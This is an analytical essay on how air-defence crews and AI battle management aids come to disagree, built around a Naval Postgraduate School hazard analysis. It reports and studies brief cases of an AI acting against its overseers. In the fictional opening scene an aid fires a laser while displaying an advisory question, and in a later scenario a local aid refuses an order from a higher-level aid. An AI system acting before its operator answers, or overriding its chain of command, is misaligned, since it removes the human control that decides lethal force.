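# Divergence between human and AI decisions in battle management, and shared concepts of operations as a safeguard

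## Battle management aids and concepts of operations

Battle management means directing sensors and weapons during a fight, including working out which objects on a screen are threats, which threat to deal with first, and what to fire at it. A battle management aid is software that tracks threats and recommends a response, or in some settings carries it out. The crew using the aid follows a concept of operations (CONOPS), a document stating how a force intends to carry out a mission with the people and systems it has. The aid doesn't follow the CONOPS unless it is programmed to, so crew and aid can reach different answers about the same missile. As a remedy, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a Naval Postgraduate School study by Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), proposed keeping the crew's CONOPS up to date and programming the same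 policies into the aid.

### One air-defence engagement

An air-defence crew and its equipment detect an object, track it, identify it, choose a response, act, and check the result.

Detection starts when a radar or another sensor picks up an object. The aid combines reports from several sensors and alerts the crew to new objects. Tracking means measuring the object repeatedly to find its speed and heading, which the software uses to calculate where it will come down. Identification means determining what the object is and whose it is. In the engagement that Cruz and colleagues modelled, the aid does most of the tracking and identifying while the crew supervises.

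These early steps are harder than they sound. In a 1993 study cited by Cruz and colleagues, Kaempf, Wolf and Miller found that operators on US Navy Aegis cruisers, which are built around a combined radar and missile system, struggled more with assessing the situation than with engaging a threat. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Software is therefore more helpful for predicting a ballistic missile's path than for judging whether the pilot of an aircraft on an odd heading means to attack.

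The next step is to choose a course of action, a specific plan for responding to the situation, such as which threat to engage first and with what. The aid estimates where each threat will hit, ranks the threats and proposes a plan. The crew can also form a plan without the aid, from the pre-planned responses in its CONOPS. The crew's plan and the aid's plan can differ at this step. The step produces an engagement command, and carrying it out is comparatively mechanical: selecting a launcher, sending the launch order and launching the interceptor.

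Finally, the sensors follow the interceptor and the aid reports a kill or a miss. After a miss, everyone repeats the loop. Cruz and colleagues modelled this check as a random draw with a fixed probability of a kill, and let the simulated defenders keep shooting until they destroyed the threat.

Real defenders have limited time, so delay in choosing a response is a hazard even when the crew chooses well. As an illustration, suppose a ship first detects a cruise missile 30 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of destroying the missile, a crew with time for a second shot after a miss will destroy it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). A crew that takes so long to choose that it gets only one shot will destroy it 70% of the time.

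### Degrees of automation

Battle management aids can be most simply distinguished by what happens if the crew does nothing. With an aid that advises, nothing fires until a person approves. An aid that acts unless stopped goes ahead after a delay, or at a preset point, unless the crew vetoes the action. An aid that acts alone selects and engages targets without any crew decision during the engagement, after people have switched the mode on and set its limits. Engineers often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

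Cruz and colleagues classify the aids slightly differently. In their "semi-automatic" setting, the aid's role ranges from only giving advice to carrying out a response under certain conditions, such as when time is short. In their "automatic" setting, the aid executes operations by itself. They regard full automation as a complete departure from the CONOPS of the time.

A fictional scene at the start of their study illustrates how easily the line between advising and acting can blur. A junior officer on night watch aboard a destroyer sees a warning that a missile is heading for an aircraft carrier, with the question "Engage Target?" Instead of answering, he telephones his captain. The aid has already charged the ship's laser, and when the missile crosses a preset threshold, the aid fires and destroys it about 1.1 nautical miles from the carrier. The screen displayed a question, as an advising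 aid would, so an officer who took it at face value would have believed that the aid could not fire until he replied. In their analysis of the engage step, Cruz and colleagues concluded that future models need the option of a manual override.

A single system can also be automated to different degrees at different steps. For example, it might track targets automatically but only advise on what to shoot. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, notes that the American Patriot and Israeli Iron Dome air-defence systems have long had fully automatic modes.

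The official setting may not describe what a crew actually does. CSET lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, among the human biases that matter especially under stress. If a crew approves everything an advising aid proposes, the aid effectively acts alone, with a delay for approval.

### Two meanings of CONOPS

Soldiers and engineers both use the term, for different documents.

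In military use, a concept of operations is an outline of a commander's plan. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as a verbal or graphic statement of what the commander intends to accomplish and how, using available resources. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* now lists a December 2025 edition of the dictionary.) The planning chapter of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) uses almost the same wording, but the publication's lexicon defines the term more narrowly, as a clear and concise statement of the course of action that a commander has chosen for a given mission. The UK Ministry of Defence adopts NATO doctrine where it can and has promulgated this publication, so Britain needs no separate definition.

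The term "course of action" can cause confusion because NATO planners use it for an option from which the staff develops a detailed plan, while Cruz and colleagues use it for the response to a particular incoming threat. The two usages differ mainly in scale, and air-defence crews need the smaller-scale one.

In engineering, a concept of operations (ConOps) describes how people will use a system, usually one that does not exist yet. In the IEEE guide (1998), a ConOps describes a proposed system's characteristics from the users' viewpoint. The document's readers include the user, the buyer, the developer, and the people responsible for training, staffing and maintenance. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, the user community normally writes the ConOps, though a buyer or developer may write one to show how they understand the users' needs.

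ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the standard that replaced the IEEE guide, splits the idea in two. SEBoK's *Concept of Operations (ConOps) (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, follows the standard's 2011 edition in defining a concept of operations as a broad outline of an organisation's assumptions or intent regarding an operation or series of operations. AcqNotes also quotes a very similar military definition, which has "commander" in place of "organization". SEBoK's *Operational Concept (glossary)* uses "operational concept" for the account of how people will use one or more specific systems. The second edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), keeps the split. Its annex on the system operational concept is normative, meaning part of the standard's requirements, while its annex on the concept of operations is only informative.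 In the standard's terms, then, what many engineers still call a ConOps is an operational concept.

A commander's CONOPS might include "Engage ballistic missiles before aircraft, and keep a third of the interceptors in reserve," while the engineers' document might include "The watch officer sees a ranked list of threats and approves or rejects the top one." Under the proposal for a shared CONOPS, the crew and the aid would share the commander's document. The engineers' document still matters because it records how the designers assumed crews would work, and a commander may since have changed how they do.

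### Intent, rules and drills

A crew's CONOPS sits among several other kinds of guidance, and the word sometimes gets stretched to cover all of them.

| Guidance | What it sets out | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | The purpose and desired end of the operation, to guide choices the plan did not foresee | The commander, with staff refining the wording | Staff, subordinate and supporting commanders |
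| CONOPS | What the force will do and how, with the resources it has | The planning staff, for approval by the commander and the next commander up | Subordinate commanders, who base their own on it, and crews |
| Rules of engagement | The circumstances, degree and manner in which forces may use force | Higher authorities, in reply to a request from the commander | Everyone who may have to use force |
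| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The detailed drills by which a crew carries out the CONOPS | Military doctrine centres and units | Crews, instructors and tactical planners |

NATO planning runs roughly as follows. The commander picks a course of action and states a refined intent. A planning group turns both into a CONOPS and, in the same stage, drafts a request for rules of engagement, to which member nations may attach their own restrictions. The commander approves the CONOPS and sends it to a higher level for a second approval. A fuller operation plan then follows in the same format. NATO writes this doctrine mainly for large headquarters, and a CONOPS at that level describes whole phases of a campaign. It does not specify which of two missiles a watch officer should shoot down first, so for that the crew relies on its unit's CONOPS and its own drills. US forces have a shared set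 of drills in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which carries Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force publication numbers and covers ballistic missiles, drones and the identification of aircraft.

A single engagement can depend on several of these documents at once. In US Air Force doctrine, the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement, but commanders normally specify in special instructions whether it extends to the defence of others. The destroyer in the fictional scene fired to protect a different ship. An aid that had the complete CONOPS but not the special instructions could recommend a shot that the crew had no authority to take, or fail to recommend one that the crew was authorised to take.

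People and software also apply guidance differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. An officer can depart from a priority in a CONOPS when it makes no sense in the current situation. A programmed policy is a rule, priority or limit from the CONOPS, encoded for the aid to apply. The aid will keep applying it unless its builders allowed exceptions.

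The hope behind sharing the document comes from how human teams work. People who train together from the same guidance tend to build a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and each other's roles. Whether software can have such a model is debatable, but a crew can at least learn to predict an aid that applies the crew's own priorities.

A divergence occurs when the crew and the aid choose different courses of action in the same situation. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which they choose the same one. A conformance test checks whether the aid's recommendations follow the current concept of operations (CONOPS) across a set of cases. An aid may pass every conformance test and still diverge from a crew that has misread the CONOPS. A crew and an aid may also agree on something the CONOPS forbids.

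### What is in service in late 2026

The best-documented military AI of this kind is used for planning and targeting, and it works at a different pace from air defence. NATO's main example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that the alliance had decided to adopt it and that US combatant commands (the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations) already used it heavily to share and analyse planning data.

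NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is fully accredited for NATO's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The system links command and control systems across the alliance and can run AI models from different companies. The milestone is a technical one, and meeting the requirements for a system is easier than learning to use it well. In March, a deputy commander at NATO's Norfolk headquarters told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do. Experience has grown since then, and Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people have used the system in exercises at the Joint Warfare Centre.

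The United States has gone further and used such tools in war. According to a Washington Post report cited in the Georgia Tech article, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. Maven picked out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped planners sort the information and set priorities. These are press accounts, not official ones. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each decision can take much longer than that because many staffs can work on a target list in parallel and start days ahead. An air defence crew facing an incoming missile has to decide immediately.

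The public record on air defence itself is thinner. Patriot and Iron Dome have long had automatic modes, but Cruz and colleagues, who were concerned with aids that use machine learning, wrote in 2021 that air and missile defence was still taking place without AI. Grosswald's *NATO ACCS Air Defence Network*, a secondary source, describes planned AI tools for NATO's air command and control system that would match radar tracks and put engagements in order. It reports that validation trials are under way and full deployment is still to come. Maven's record is therefore good evidence that armed forces will rely on AI recommendations in combat, but weak evidence of how a crew would work with an aid when a missile is two minutes away.

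In air defence, a crew and a battle management aid each decide what to do about the same threat. The crew draws on its concept of operations (CONOPS) and related guidance, while the aid relies on what its builders programmed or trained into it. If their choices differ, the crew may have only seconds to work out which is right.

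## Finding where the crew and the aid can disagree

A crew with only seconds to settle a disagreement with its battle management aid is better off if someone has looked for it beforehand. Engineers do this with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. The place to start is the analysis by Cruz and colleagues, which describes the risk of such disagreements and proposes a shared CONOPS as the remedy.

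The team consisted of five systems engineering students. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency, which develops American missile defences, two were specialists with the US Army, and one was a Marine Corps pilot. They had no AI-enabled aid to test, so they reasoned from models, hypothetical scenarios and their own experience.

### From a model to a list of failures

The team began with a functional model, a diagram of what has to happen in an engagement regardless of who or what does it. It groups the steps into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment. The "communicate" function also includes choosing a course of action, so any difference between the crew's plan and the aid's would appear there.

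They then went through the model and listed 30 safety concerns. For each, they noted the functions and equipment involved and classified the possible failures as operational (a launcher malfunctions), AI programming (the aid labels a hostile aircraft as harmless), adversarial (an enemy hacks the network) or human-machine interaction (an operator misreads a display). The concerns about choosing a course of action include a crew that mistrusts the aid, a recommendation that arrives late, and an outdated or insufficient CONOPS.

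From this list they drew four problems to study more closely: recommendations that differ from the crew's CONOPS and its tactics, techniques and procedures, misidentified threats, contradictions between aids at different command posts, and wrong recommendations. Wrong recommendations can turn up anywhere, so the team wrote scenarios only for the other three problems.

For each scenario they drew a failure tree. An analyst starts with the harm, asks what could have led to it, and then asks the same about each answer until the branches end in specific failures, called failure modes. One branch might trace a warhead landing on a city to an interceptor that left too late, the late launch to a late order, and the late order to a crew that was still comparing two plans. Engineers and commanders can address that last cause.

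Finally, the team rated every failure mode for likelihood, on a five-step scale from low to high, and for impact, on a five-step scale from negligible to critical. They combined the two into a risk rating of Low, Moderate or High.

### The missile-defence scenario

An intercontinental ballistic missile is flying towards the continental United States, and the defenders suspect that it has a nuclear warhead. Sensors pick it up and pass the track along the command network. Military leaders follow their standard procedures to devise a course of action, while the AI uses the information to devise its own, "separate (though not necessarily different)" from theirs. The crew then engages the missile, following either the AI's recommendation or its own CONOPS.

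In this scenario, the plans can differ even if nobody has made a mistake, because they come from separate processes. Nobody compares them until the crew has to choose. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, compared with 100 seconds for a cruise missile first seen at 30 kilometres, but detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight use up much of that half hour.

At the top of the failure tree is the loss of life and assets, whether from the missile or from collateral damage by the interceptors. Below it are four hazards:

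- a response that comes too late;
- an ineffective countermeasure;
- an interceptor aimed at the wrong object, since a missile may release decoys and debris along with its warhead;
- an interception in a bad place or at a bad time.

The team divided the causes of each hazard into user failures and AI failures. That gave them 15 failure modes, seven for the users and eight for the AI.

This division works badly for disagreements. "Conflicting recommendations" describes a relation between two plans, but the tree has no place for relations, and Cruz and colleagues filed it under user failure. In an earlier table, they had classified the same failure mode as partly operational and partly AI programming, with no human-machine element. Investigators who find a conflict listed as a user failure will probably start by looking for what the user did wrong.

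### The ratings

Five of the failure modes bear directly on the crew, its CONOPS and its disagreement with the aid.

| Failure mode | Likelihood, and the reason given | Impact, and the reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late decision | High: the leaders have a different plan from the AI's | Critical: lives and assets are at stake | High |
| Conflicting recommendations | Medium high: user and aid may not follow the same process | Critical: a user who distrusts the aid may decide wrongly | High |
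| Decision delayed by a conflict | Medium high: the user may hesitate, especially when the AI has a different plan | Serious: lives and assets are at stake | High |
| Outdated CONOPS | Low: the Department of Defense requires regular updates | Moderate: the team gives no specific reason | Low |
| CONOPS or training failure | Medium high: people do not always follow updating and training standards | Moderate: users may lack the right training or information | Moderate |

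A late decision is the only one of the 15 failure modes with the highest rating on both scales. The team rated the aid as unlikely to fail to give a recommendation in time. In their view, then, the delay comes from people, largely because they have two plans to reconcile. Cruz and colleagues concluded that users and AI must follow the same standards.

### The remedy and its causal logic

Each failure in the table can lead to the next. The CONOPS goes out of date, or the aid's builders never program it in. The crew and the aid then choose by different rules, so they produce different plans. The crew has to work out which plan to trust, and either picks the worse one or takes so long that the interceptor can no longer reach the missile.

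Cruz and colleagues propose to break this chain in several places. Commanders would give the crew a current CONOPS, together with the tactical policies that the aid applies. Programmers would put matching policies into the aid and update them whenever the CONOPS changes. Both measures address the cause of the conflict. A crew that knows from these policies how the aid ranks threats can also often guess why it has recommended something odd.

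Training is meant to help the crew use the document under pressure, since a crew that has read a priority list only once may not remember it when a missile is incoming. The last part of the remedy, a required reaction time, limits how long a disagreement can last but doesn't prevent one. If the crew hasn't answered in that time, the aid recalculates from the latest data and alerts the crew to its new recommendation.

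Most of this work has to begin before anyone uses the aid. The team's schedule places the CONOPS, training standards and time limits in the earliest phase of development, when engineers are still refining the concept. Programming comes later, and updating, distribution and refresher training continue for as long as the aid is in service.

The team wrote that distributing the current CONOPS and policies "will help ensure" that human and AI decisions correlate, but a page later it wrote that regular updates "will ensure" this. Only the weaker claim is defensible, because two parties with identical rules can still reach different decisions if one believes an object is a warhead and the other believes it is a decoy.

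Agreement between the crew and the aid helps only as much as the policy they share is good. Bonnie Johnson, who advised the students, presented an example in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022). It comes from a thesis by Daniel Edwards, who simulated a ship defending itself with a laser against a swarm of drones. When the ship shot at the closest drone first, it won 106 of 161 simulations (66%). When it shot at the armed drone first, it won 100 of 112 (89%). A crew and an aid that both followed the closest-first rule would agree every time and still lose about a third of their fights. If the aid alone had used the better rule, its disagreement with the crew would have been a valuable warning.

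For several AI failures, the team also proposes that the aid use the crew's recommendation as data and then make the best decision it can. The crew may know something that the sensors don't. But an aid that favours whatever the crew proposes will agree with it more often without being right more often, so the crew will learn very little from its agreement. A sensible precaution would be for the aid to record its own recommendation before it receives the crew's.

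### How much of the analysis holds up

The risk ratings are much weaker than the reasoning. Cruz and colleagues call the risks "unquantifiable" because the study is hypothetical, and say they rated them from experience. They recommend a quantified analysis once real aids exist. Part of their experience was with the Risk Management Framework, a process from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the armed forces use to assess the security and privacy of information systems. The framework is reasonable for judging how exposed a network is to hackers, but it doesn't help estimate how often a crew and an aid will plan differently. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis, criticises risk matrices more generally, on the grounds that analysts who use them overlook hazards they can't quantify until something goes wrong.

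The Low rating for an outdated CONOPS is the hardest to accept. The team considered an outdated CONOPS unlikely because the rules require updates, but gave a CONOPS or training failure a medium-high likelihood because people don't always follow those rules. With that likelihood, an outdated CONOPS would rate Moderate, as limited training did for the same likelihood and impact. Its moderate impact also looks too low, since an old CONOPS could cause a critical conflict over a nuclear missile. With critical impact as well, it would rate High.

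The AI's side of the tree has a similar confusion, because a failure to update a time-sensitive recommendation appears there twice with different ratings. The team rated it Low where they assumed that programmers would make the aid update continually, and High where they assumed that the aid might not be following the same process as the user. So some of the ratings describe the risk with safeguards working, and others describe it without them. Safety engineers normally rate the risk separately before and after safeguards, so that readers can see what the safeguards are supposed to achieve. Without that separation, readers can't tell from the ratings how much a shared CONOPS would reduce the risk.

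The conclusions contain further inconsistencies. Conflicting guidance has a medium likelihood and only a minor impact there, but two pages later the broader problem of distrust has a medium-low probability and severe consequences. In the text, distrust, poor training data and bias have probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and a severity of 4 each, but in the final risk chart 2, 3 and 4 are the severities. The team seems to have swapped the axes. Since level 2 on their impact scale is "minor", the same mistake may explain the minor impact given for conflicting guidance. In any case, a conflict that could let a nuclear warhead through can't be minor, so the "critical" rating should stand, though the likelihood remains unknown.

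Readers can ignore the scenario's overall rating. Cruz and colleagues averaged all the risks and got Moderate, although they rated six of the 15 failure modes High in their detailed analysis. An average is the wrong measure when one failure is enough to lose a city, and analysts could lower it by adding harmless failure modes to the list. It is also unclear how the team calculated the rating. If Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, the missile-defence scenario averages 2.1 and their ship-defence scenario averages 2.2, yet they rated the ship scenario High.

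The tree also has no branch for a crew and an aid that agree and are both wrong. The team knew of this danger. In their conclusions, they mention the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down a civilian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone on board. They cite researcher Jai Galliott, who wrote that overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface had kept the crew from intervening. But none of the 15 failure modes covers overreliance. This is a serious omission because the study's remedy is to make people and software agree more often, and a crew that expects the aid to follow the crew's own CONOPS might check it less.

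The map and the chain of causes still hold, because neither depends on the numbers. The map locates the disagreement at the choice of a course of action, where the two plans first meet. The chain explains how an old document could lead to a missed interception. It also separates two harms that a crew might otherwise confuse, choosing the wrong plan and choosing the right one too late. Matching policies would probably remove some conflicts, but the team didn't test this remedy on a crew, so the size of its effect is unknown. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a summary of the wider project to which the students contributed, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) call for additional risk analysis of these scenarios.

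### The remedy among four safety strategies

That project sorted the ways of making military AI safe into four strategies, which Johnson explains as follows. Inherently safe design makes an AI system robust to uncertainty in its training data, for example by using a model that designers can interpret. Safety reserves are extra margins, such as more thorough checks on the training data and more time for training the model. A safe-fail strategy keeps the system safe when it goes wrong. Operators can override the system, or it detects its own uncertainty, alerts them and reverts to manual operation. Procedural safeguards are measures that people carry out during operations, beyond those designed into the system, such as audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation.

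A shared CONOPS is best understood as a procedural safeguard, because its protection comes from people repeatedly keeping the aid's policies consistent with the crew's document. For each change, they have to revise the CONOPS, distribute it, update the aid and train the crew. If they skip a step, the aid may keep working normally with the old policy, and the screen may not show the mismatch.

For this reason, safety engineers generally trust procedures less than other protections. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, ranks procedures and training last in its order of preference, below design changes, engineered safety features and warning devices. Cruz and colleagues used the same standard to trace their failure modes. By the standard's order of preference, a shared CONOPS should supplement safe-fail measures such as a manual override, which still work when the documents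 don't match.

### Analysing the crew and the aid as a team

Fault trees struggle with disagreements because a disagreement doesn't require anything to fail. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, was built for such problems and treats accidents as problems of control. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares it with fault trees and notes that STPA also covers accidents caused by interactions between components that all work. Pereira, Lee and Howard had already applied a system-theoretic analysis to missile defence in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (2006), which examined the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, a combination of elements that began as independent developments.

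An STPA analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which system states could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe, and finally for the reasons someone or something might give them. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and disagreements between a crew and an aid could make an order to fire unsafe in all four, as these invented examples show.

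| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The aid recommends firing, but the crew's CONOPS reserves the last interceptors for a later wave, and the missile hits a defended base |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The crew's rules allow a shot at an aircraft that the aid has correctly identified as friendly |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew compares the two plans for 40 seconds, and the interceptor can no longer reach the missile |
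| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The crew cancels a salvo after one interceptor, while the aid's plan depends on two |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) states that every controller in such a structure has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's picture of the situation, which *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) adds may be inaccurate. The control algorithm is how the controller decides what to do. This distinction shows what a shared CONOPS can fix much more clearly than the failure tree does. A shared CONOPS brings the crew's and the aid's control algorithms closer together, but if their process models differ, they apply the same rules to different pictures of the situation.

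Several groups have since adapted the method for teams. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes how teammates coordinate, help each other and change who has authority, so that analysts can search those interactions for hazards. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the method extended for coordination to simulated drone swarms at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

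Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), three engineers at the firm Synoptix, propose a lighter method in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They want developers to look for these failures during design ("left shifting" means doing work earlier in a project). Using an idea from LaMonica and colleagues, they draw the human and the machine as two parallel loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. The analyst marks every point where information crosses from one loop to the other, asks what could go wrong there, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

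Larwood and colleagues guide the search with sets of standard questions, which they call lenses. One lens covers human intent, including whether the person uses the machine's output as the designer meant, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. Another covers the machine's behaviour, including how accurate and biased it is, whether the same input always gets the same answer, whether a tiny change in the input can flip the answer, how it reports uncertainty, and how it handles situations at the edge of what it was designed for.

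The worked example is similar to the missile-defence scenario. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. An air traffic controller and an AI each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller can use either plan. The example is fictional, but it was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The analysis identified two problems with the AI's recommendations, which are that they can change too often and that the controller can't always understand them in time. A controller who keeps getting such advice may start to ignore the AI, or may follow it without understanding it. The suggested countermeasures include warnings when the AI is near its design limits, training that gives operators an appropriate level of trust, and monitoring for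 unusual patterns in how often operators accept the AI's advice.

The question about stability applies to the proposal by Cruz and colleagues that the aid recalculate and present a new recommendation if the crew hasn't answered in time. A crew halfway through comparing two plans would then have to start again with less time. The required reaction time could thus prolong the delay it is supposed to end, unless the display makes clear what has changed and why.

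Larwood and colleagues' newer method has no fixed procedure for tracing failures, and they illustrate it with a single invented case. It doesn't rate likelihood or impact, so it avoids the errors in the 2021 ratings but leaves developers to decide what to fix first. When an aid is still being designed, an unrated list of plausible failures is more useful than a ranking that differs from page to page.

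Their lenses also don't cover policy. An aid could be accurate, stable and easy to understand while applying last year's priorities. The engineers encourage others to add lenses, and an air-defence team could add one that checks whether the crew's CONOPS and the aid's programmed policies would lead to the same course of action, given the same picture of the threat. The team could apply it to specific situations, such as two missiles arriving when one interceptor is left, or an aircraft that stops answering its radio while heading for the ship.

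## Working out why they disagree

Comparing the crew's policies with the aid's won't explain every disagreement. One side may have newer radar data, or an officer may have misread the screen. Someone has to find out what caused the disagreement before anyone rewrites the CONOPS.

### One interceptor, two sites

Suppose a battery has one interceptor left. One missile is heading for a port and another for an airfield, and the interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping either one. The aid still applies last year's CONOPS, in which the port has a value of 6 and the airfield 4. Multiplying each site's value by the chance of saving it gives 4.8 for defending the port and 3.2 for the airfield, so the aid recommends the port. The crew is using a newer CONOPS in which the values are reversed, so by the same calculation they want to defend the airfield.

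Updating the aid cures this conflict, because with the newer values it also gets 4.8 for the airfield.

Suppose instead that both sides have the newer values, but the aid's track puts the chance of stopping the airfield missile at only 0.4. The aid then scores defending the airfield at 2.4 (0.4 × 6) and the port at 3.2 (0.8 × 4), so it recommends the port again. The screen looks the same as before, and a crew that remembers the trouble with the old values may well assume that someone forgot the update, when the disagreement is actually about the missile's flight path.

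With the newer values, the airfield is the better choice as long as the chance of stopping its missile is above 0.53 (3.2 ÷ 6). The crew and the aid can therefore differ quite a lot about the track and still make the same choice, as they would with estimates of 0.8 and 0.6. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.50 would lead to different choices, but the two options would then have nearly the same expected value.

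A crew that can't tell whose track is right should still lean towards its own plan in this case. Following the aid loses 1.6 points of expected value if the crew's track is right, while ignoring it loses only 0.8 if the aid's track is right. The crew should therefore switch to the port only if it considers the aid's track at least twice as likely to be right as its own. No crew will do this calculation with two missiles in the air, but planners can do it beforehand and build the answer into a drill.

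Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the aid has the old values and a faulty track that puts the chance of stopping the port missile at 0.4. It gets 2.4 for the port and 3.2 for the airfield, so it agrees with the crew. Repairing the track will improve the aid but make it disagree with the crew, which will lower the agreement rate.

### Six causes and what a document can do about them

Divergence has six main causes, including old values and a different track, and any of them could produce the same disagreement over the same two sites.

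| Cause | How it could arise at the two sites | What a shared CONOPS can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | The aid's track gives a 0.4 chance at the airfield, while the crew assumes 0.8 | Very little, though it can state whose track takes precedence |
| Different rules | The aid applies last year's values | Cure it, if both sides really use the same edition |
| Different goals | The aid maximises the value saved in this attack, while the crew needs the airfield to launch aircraft tomorrow | Help, if programmers can turn the purpose into something the aid calculates |
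| Different timing | The aid has recalculated from a newer track than the one the crew is discussing | Set a cut-off for new data, without making anyone faster |
| Misread display | The aid recommends the airfield, but the officer reads the label of the other missile | Require a read-back, which catches some errors |
| Distrust | The crew has no better plan but won't follow a machine | Help indirectly, by making the aid easier to predict |

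Rules and goals are easy to confuse. A rule settles the cases its writers anticipated, and a difference in goals shows up in the other cases. Cruz and colleagues' third scenario gives an example with two aids at different levels of command. Bombers launch cruise missiles at a forward airfield from beyond the range of the airfield's sensors. The higher-level aid, which has a plan for the whole defence, tells the local aid to deal with the bombers. The local aid refuses and targets the cruise missiles. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, since destroying the bombers prevents later attacks and destroying the missiles saves the airfield now. They also list what could make this worse, including a higher-level aid that can't process a refusal and a local response that nobody reports upwards. The conflict over goals then becomes a conflict over information as well.

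After an exercise, analysts can separate most of the causes by changing one thing at a time. They first ask the crew what it believed the aid had recommended, which exposes a misread display, and compare the times of the data each side used. Then they rerun the aid with the crew's track. If its recommendation changes to match the crew's, the cause was information. Rerunning it with the crew's values tests for a difference in rules. If the recommendation still differs after both changes are made together, the aid may be optimizing for a goal that isn't in the document. If the crew agrees that the aid's plan was better but would still have refused it, the cause is distrust. These tests depend on good recordings, since people's memories of a stressful minute are unreliable.

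### What a shared mental model would change

According to *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a US expert committee of the National Academies, shared mental models matter because they let teammates predict what the others will need and do. A person's model covers the current situation, how it is changing and which cues matter. Research on teams distinguishes taskwork (such as procedures and equipment limits) from teamwork (such as roles and who needs what information), and a team may be good at one but poor at the other.

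There is some evidence for this in people. Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly a simulated combat aircraft together, and pairs with more similar mental models tended to cooperate and perform better. This finding is a correlation, and the study did not include human-AI pairs.

The theory predicts that a CONOPS shared by a crew and an aid will mainly reduce conflicts over rules. The document contains the lasting part of a mental model (priorities, roles and likely contingencies), but not changing facts such as a missile's position.

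Shared rules can also make the remaining disagreements more informative, a benefit that an agreement rate would not measure. If the crew knows that the aid applies the current values, and it still recommends the port, they can infer that its track probably differs from their own, and check that first.

But the analogy with human teams is limited. Software doesn't anticipate a crew's needs unless someone builds it to. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate because users may expect too much of it, and prefers terms such as "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the term but conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates. It judged that people working with AI would outperform either alone only if they could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, decide accurately using its input, and control it in time.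 A shared CONOPS mainly helps with prediction. The committee also found that nobody had measured the relative importance of the elements of teamwork, so the theory doesn't yet provide an estimate of how large the benefit would be.

### USS Vincennes: the data were right

USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The official inquiry attributed the mistake mainly to the crew, not to the ship's Aegis combat system. Galliott, whom Cruz and colleagues cite, instead blamed overconfidence in Aegis and a poor interface, which suggests that the machine made the mistake while people looked on.

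According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Aegis performed as designed and its sensor data were accurate. The crew had to identify the type of aircraft because Aegis could not. One operator picked up a military identification signal and reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft, because the operator had left the equipment's range setting on the airport instead of moving it to follow the airliner. Another crew member later reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that person's own console would have shown it climbing steadily. The senior air-defence officer passed these reports to the captain without checking a console directly in front of him, which would have shown the same climb.

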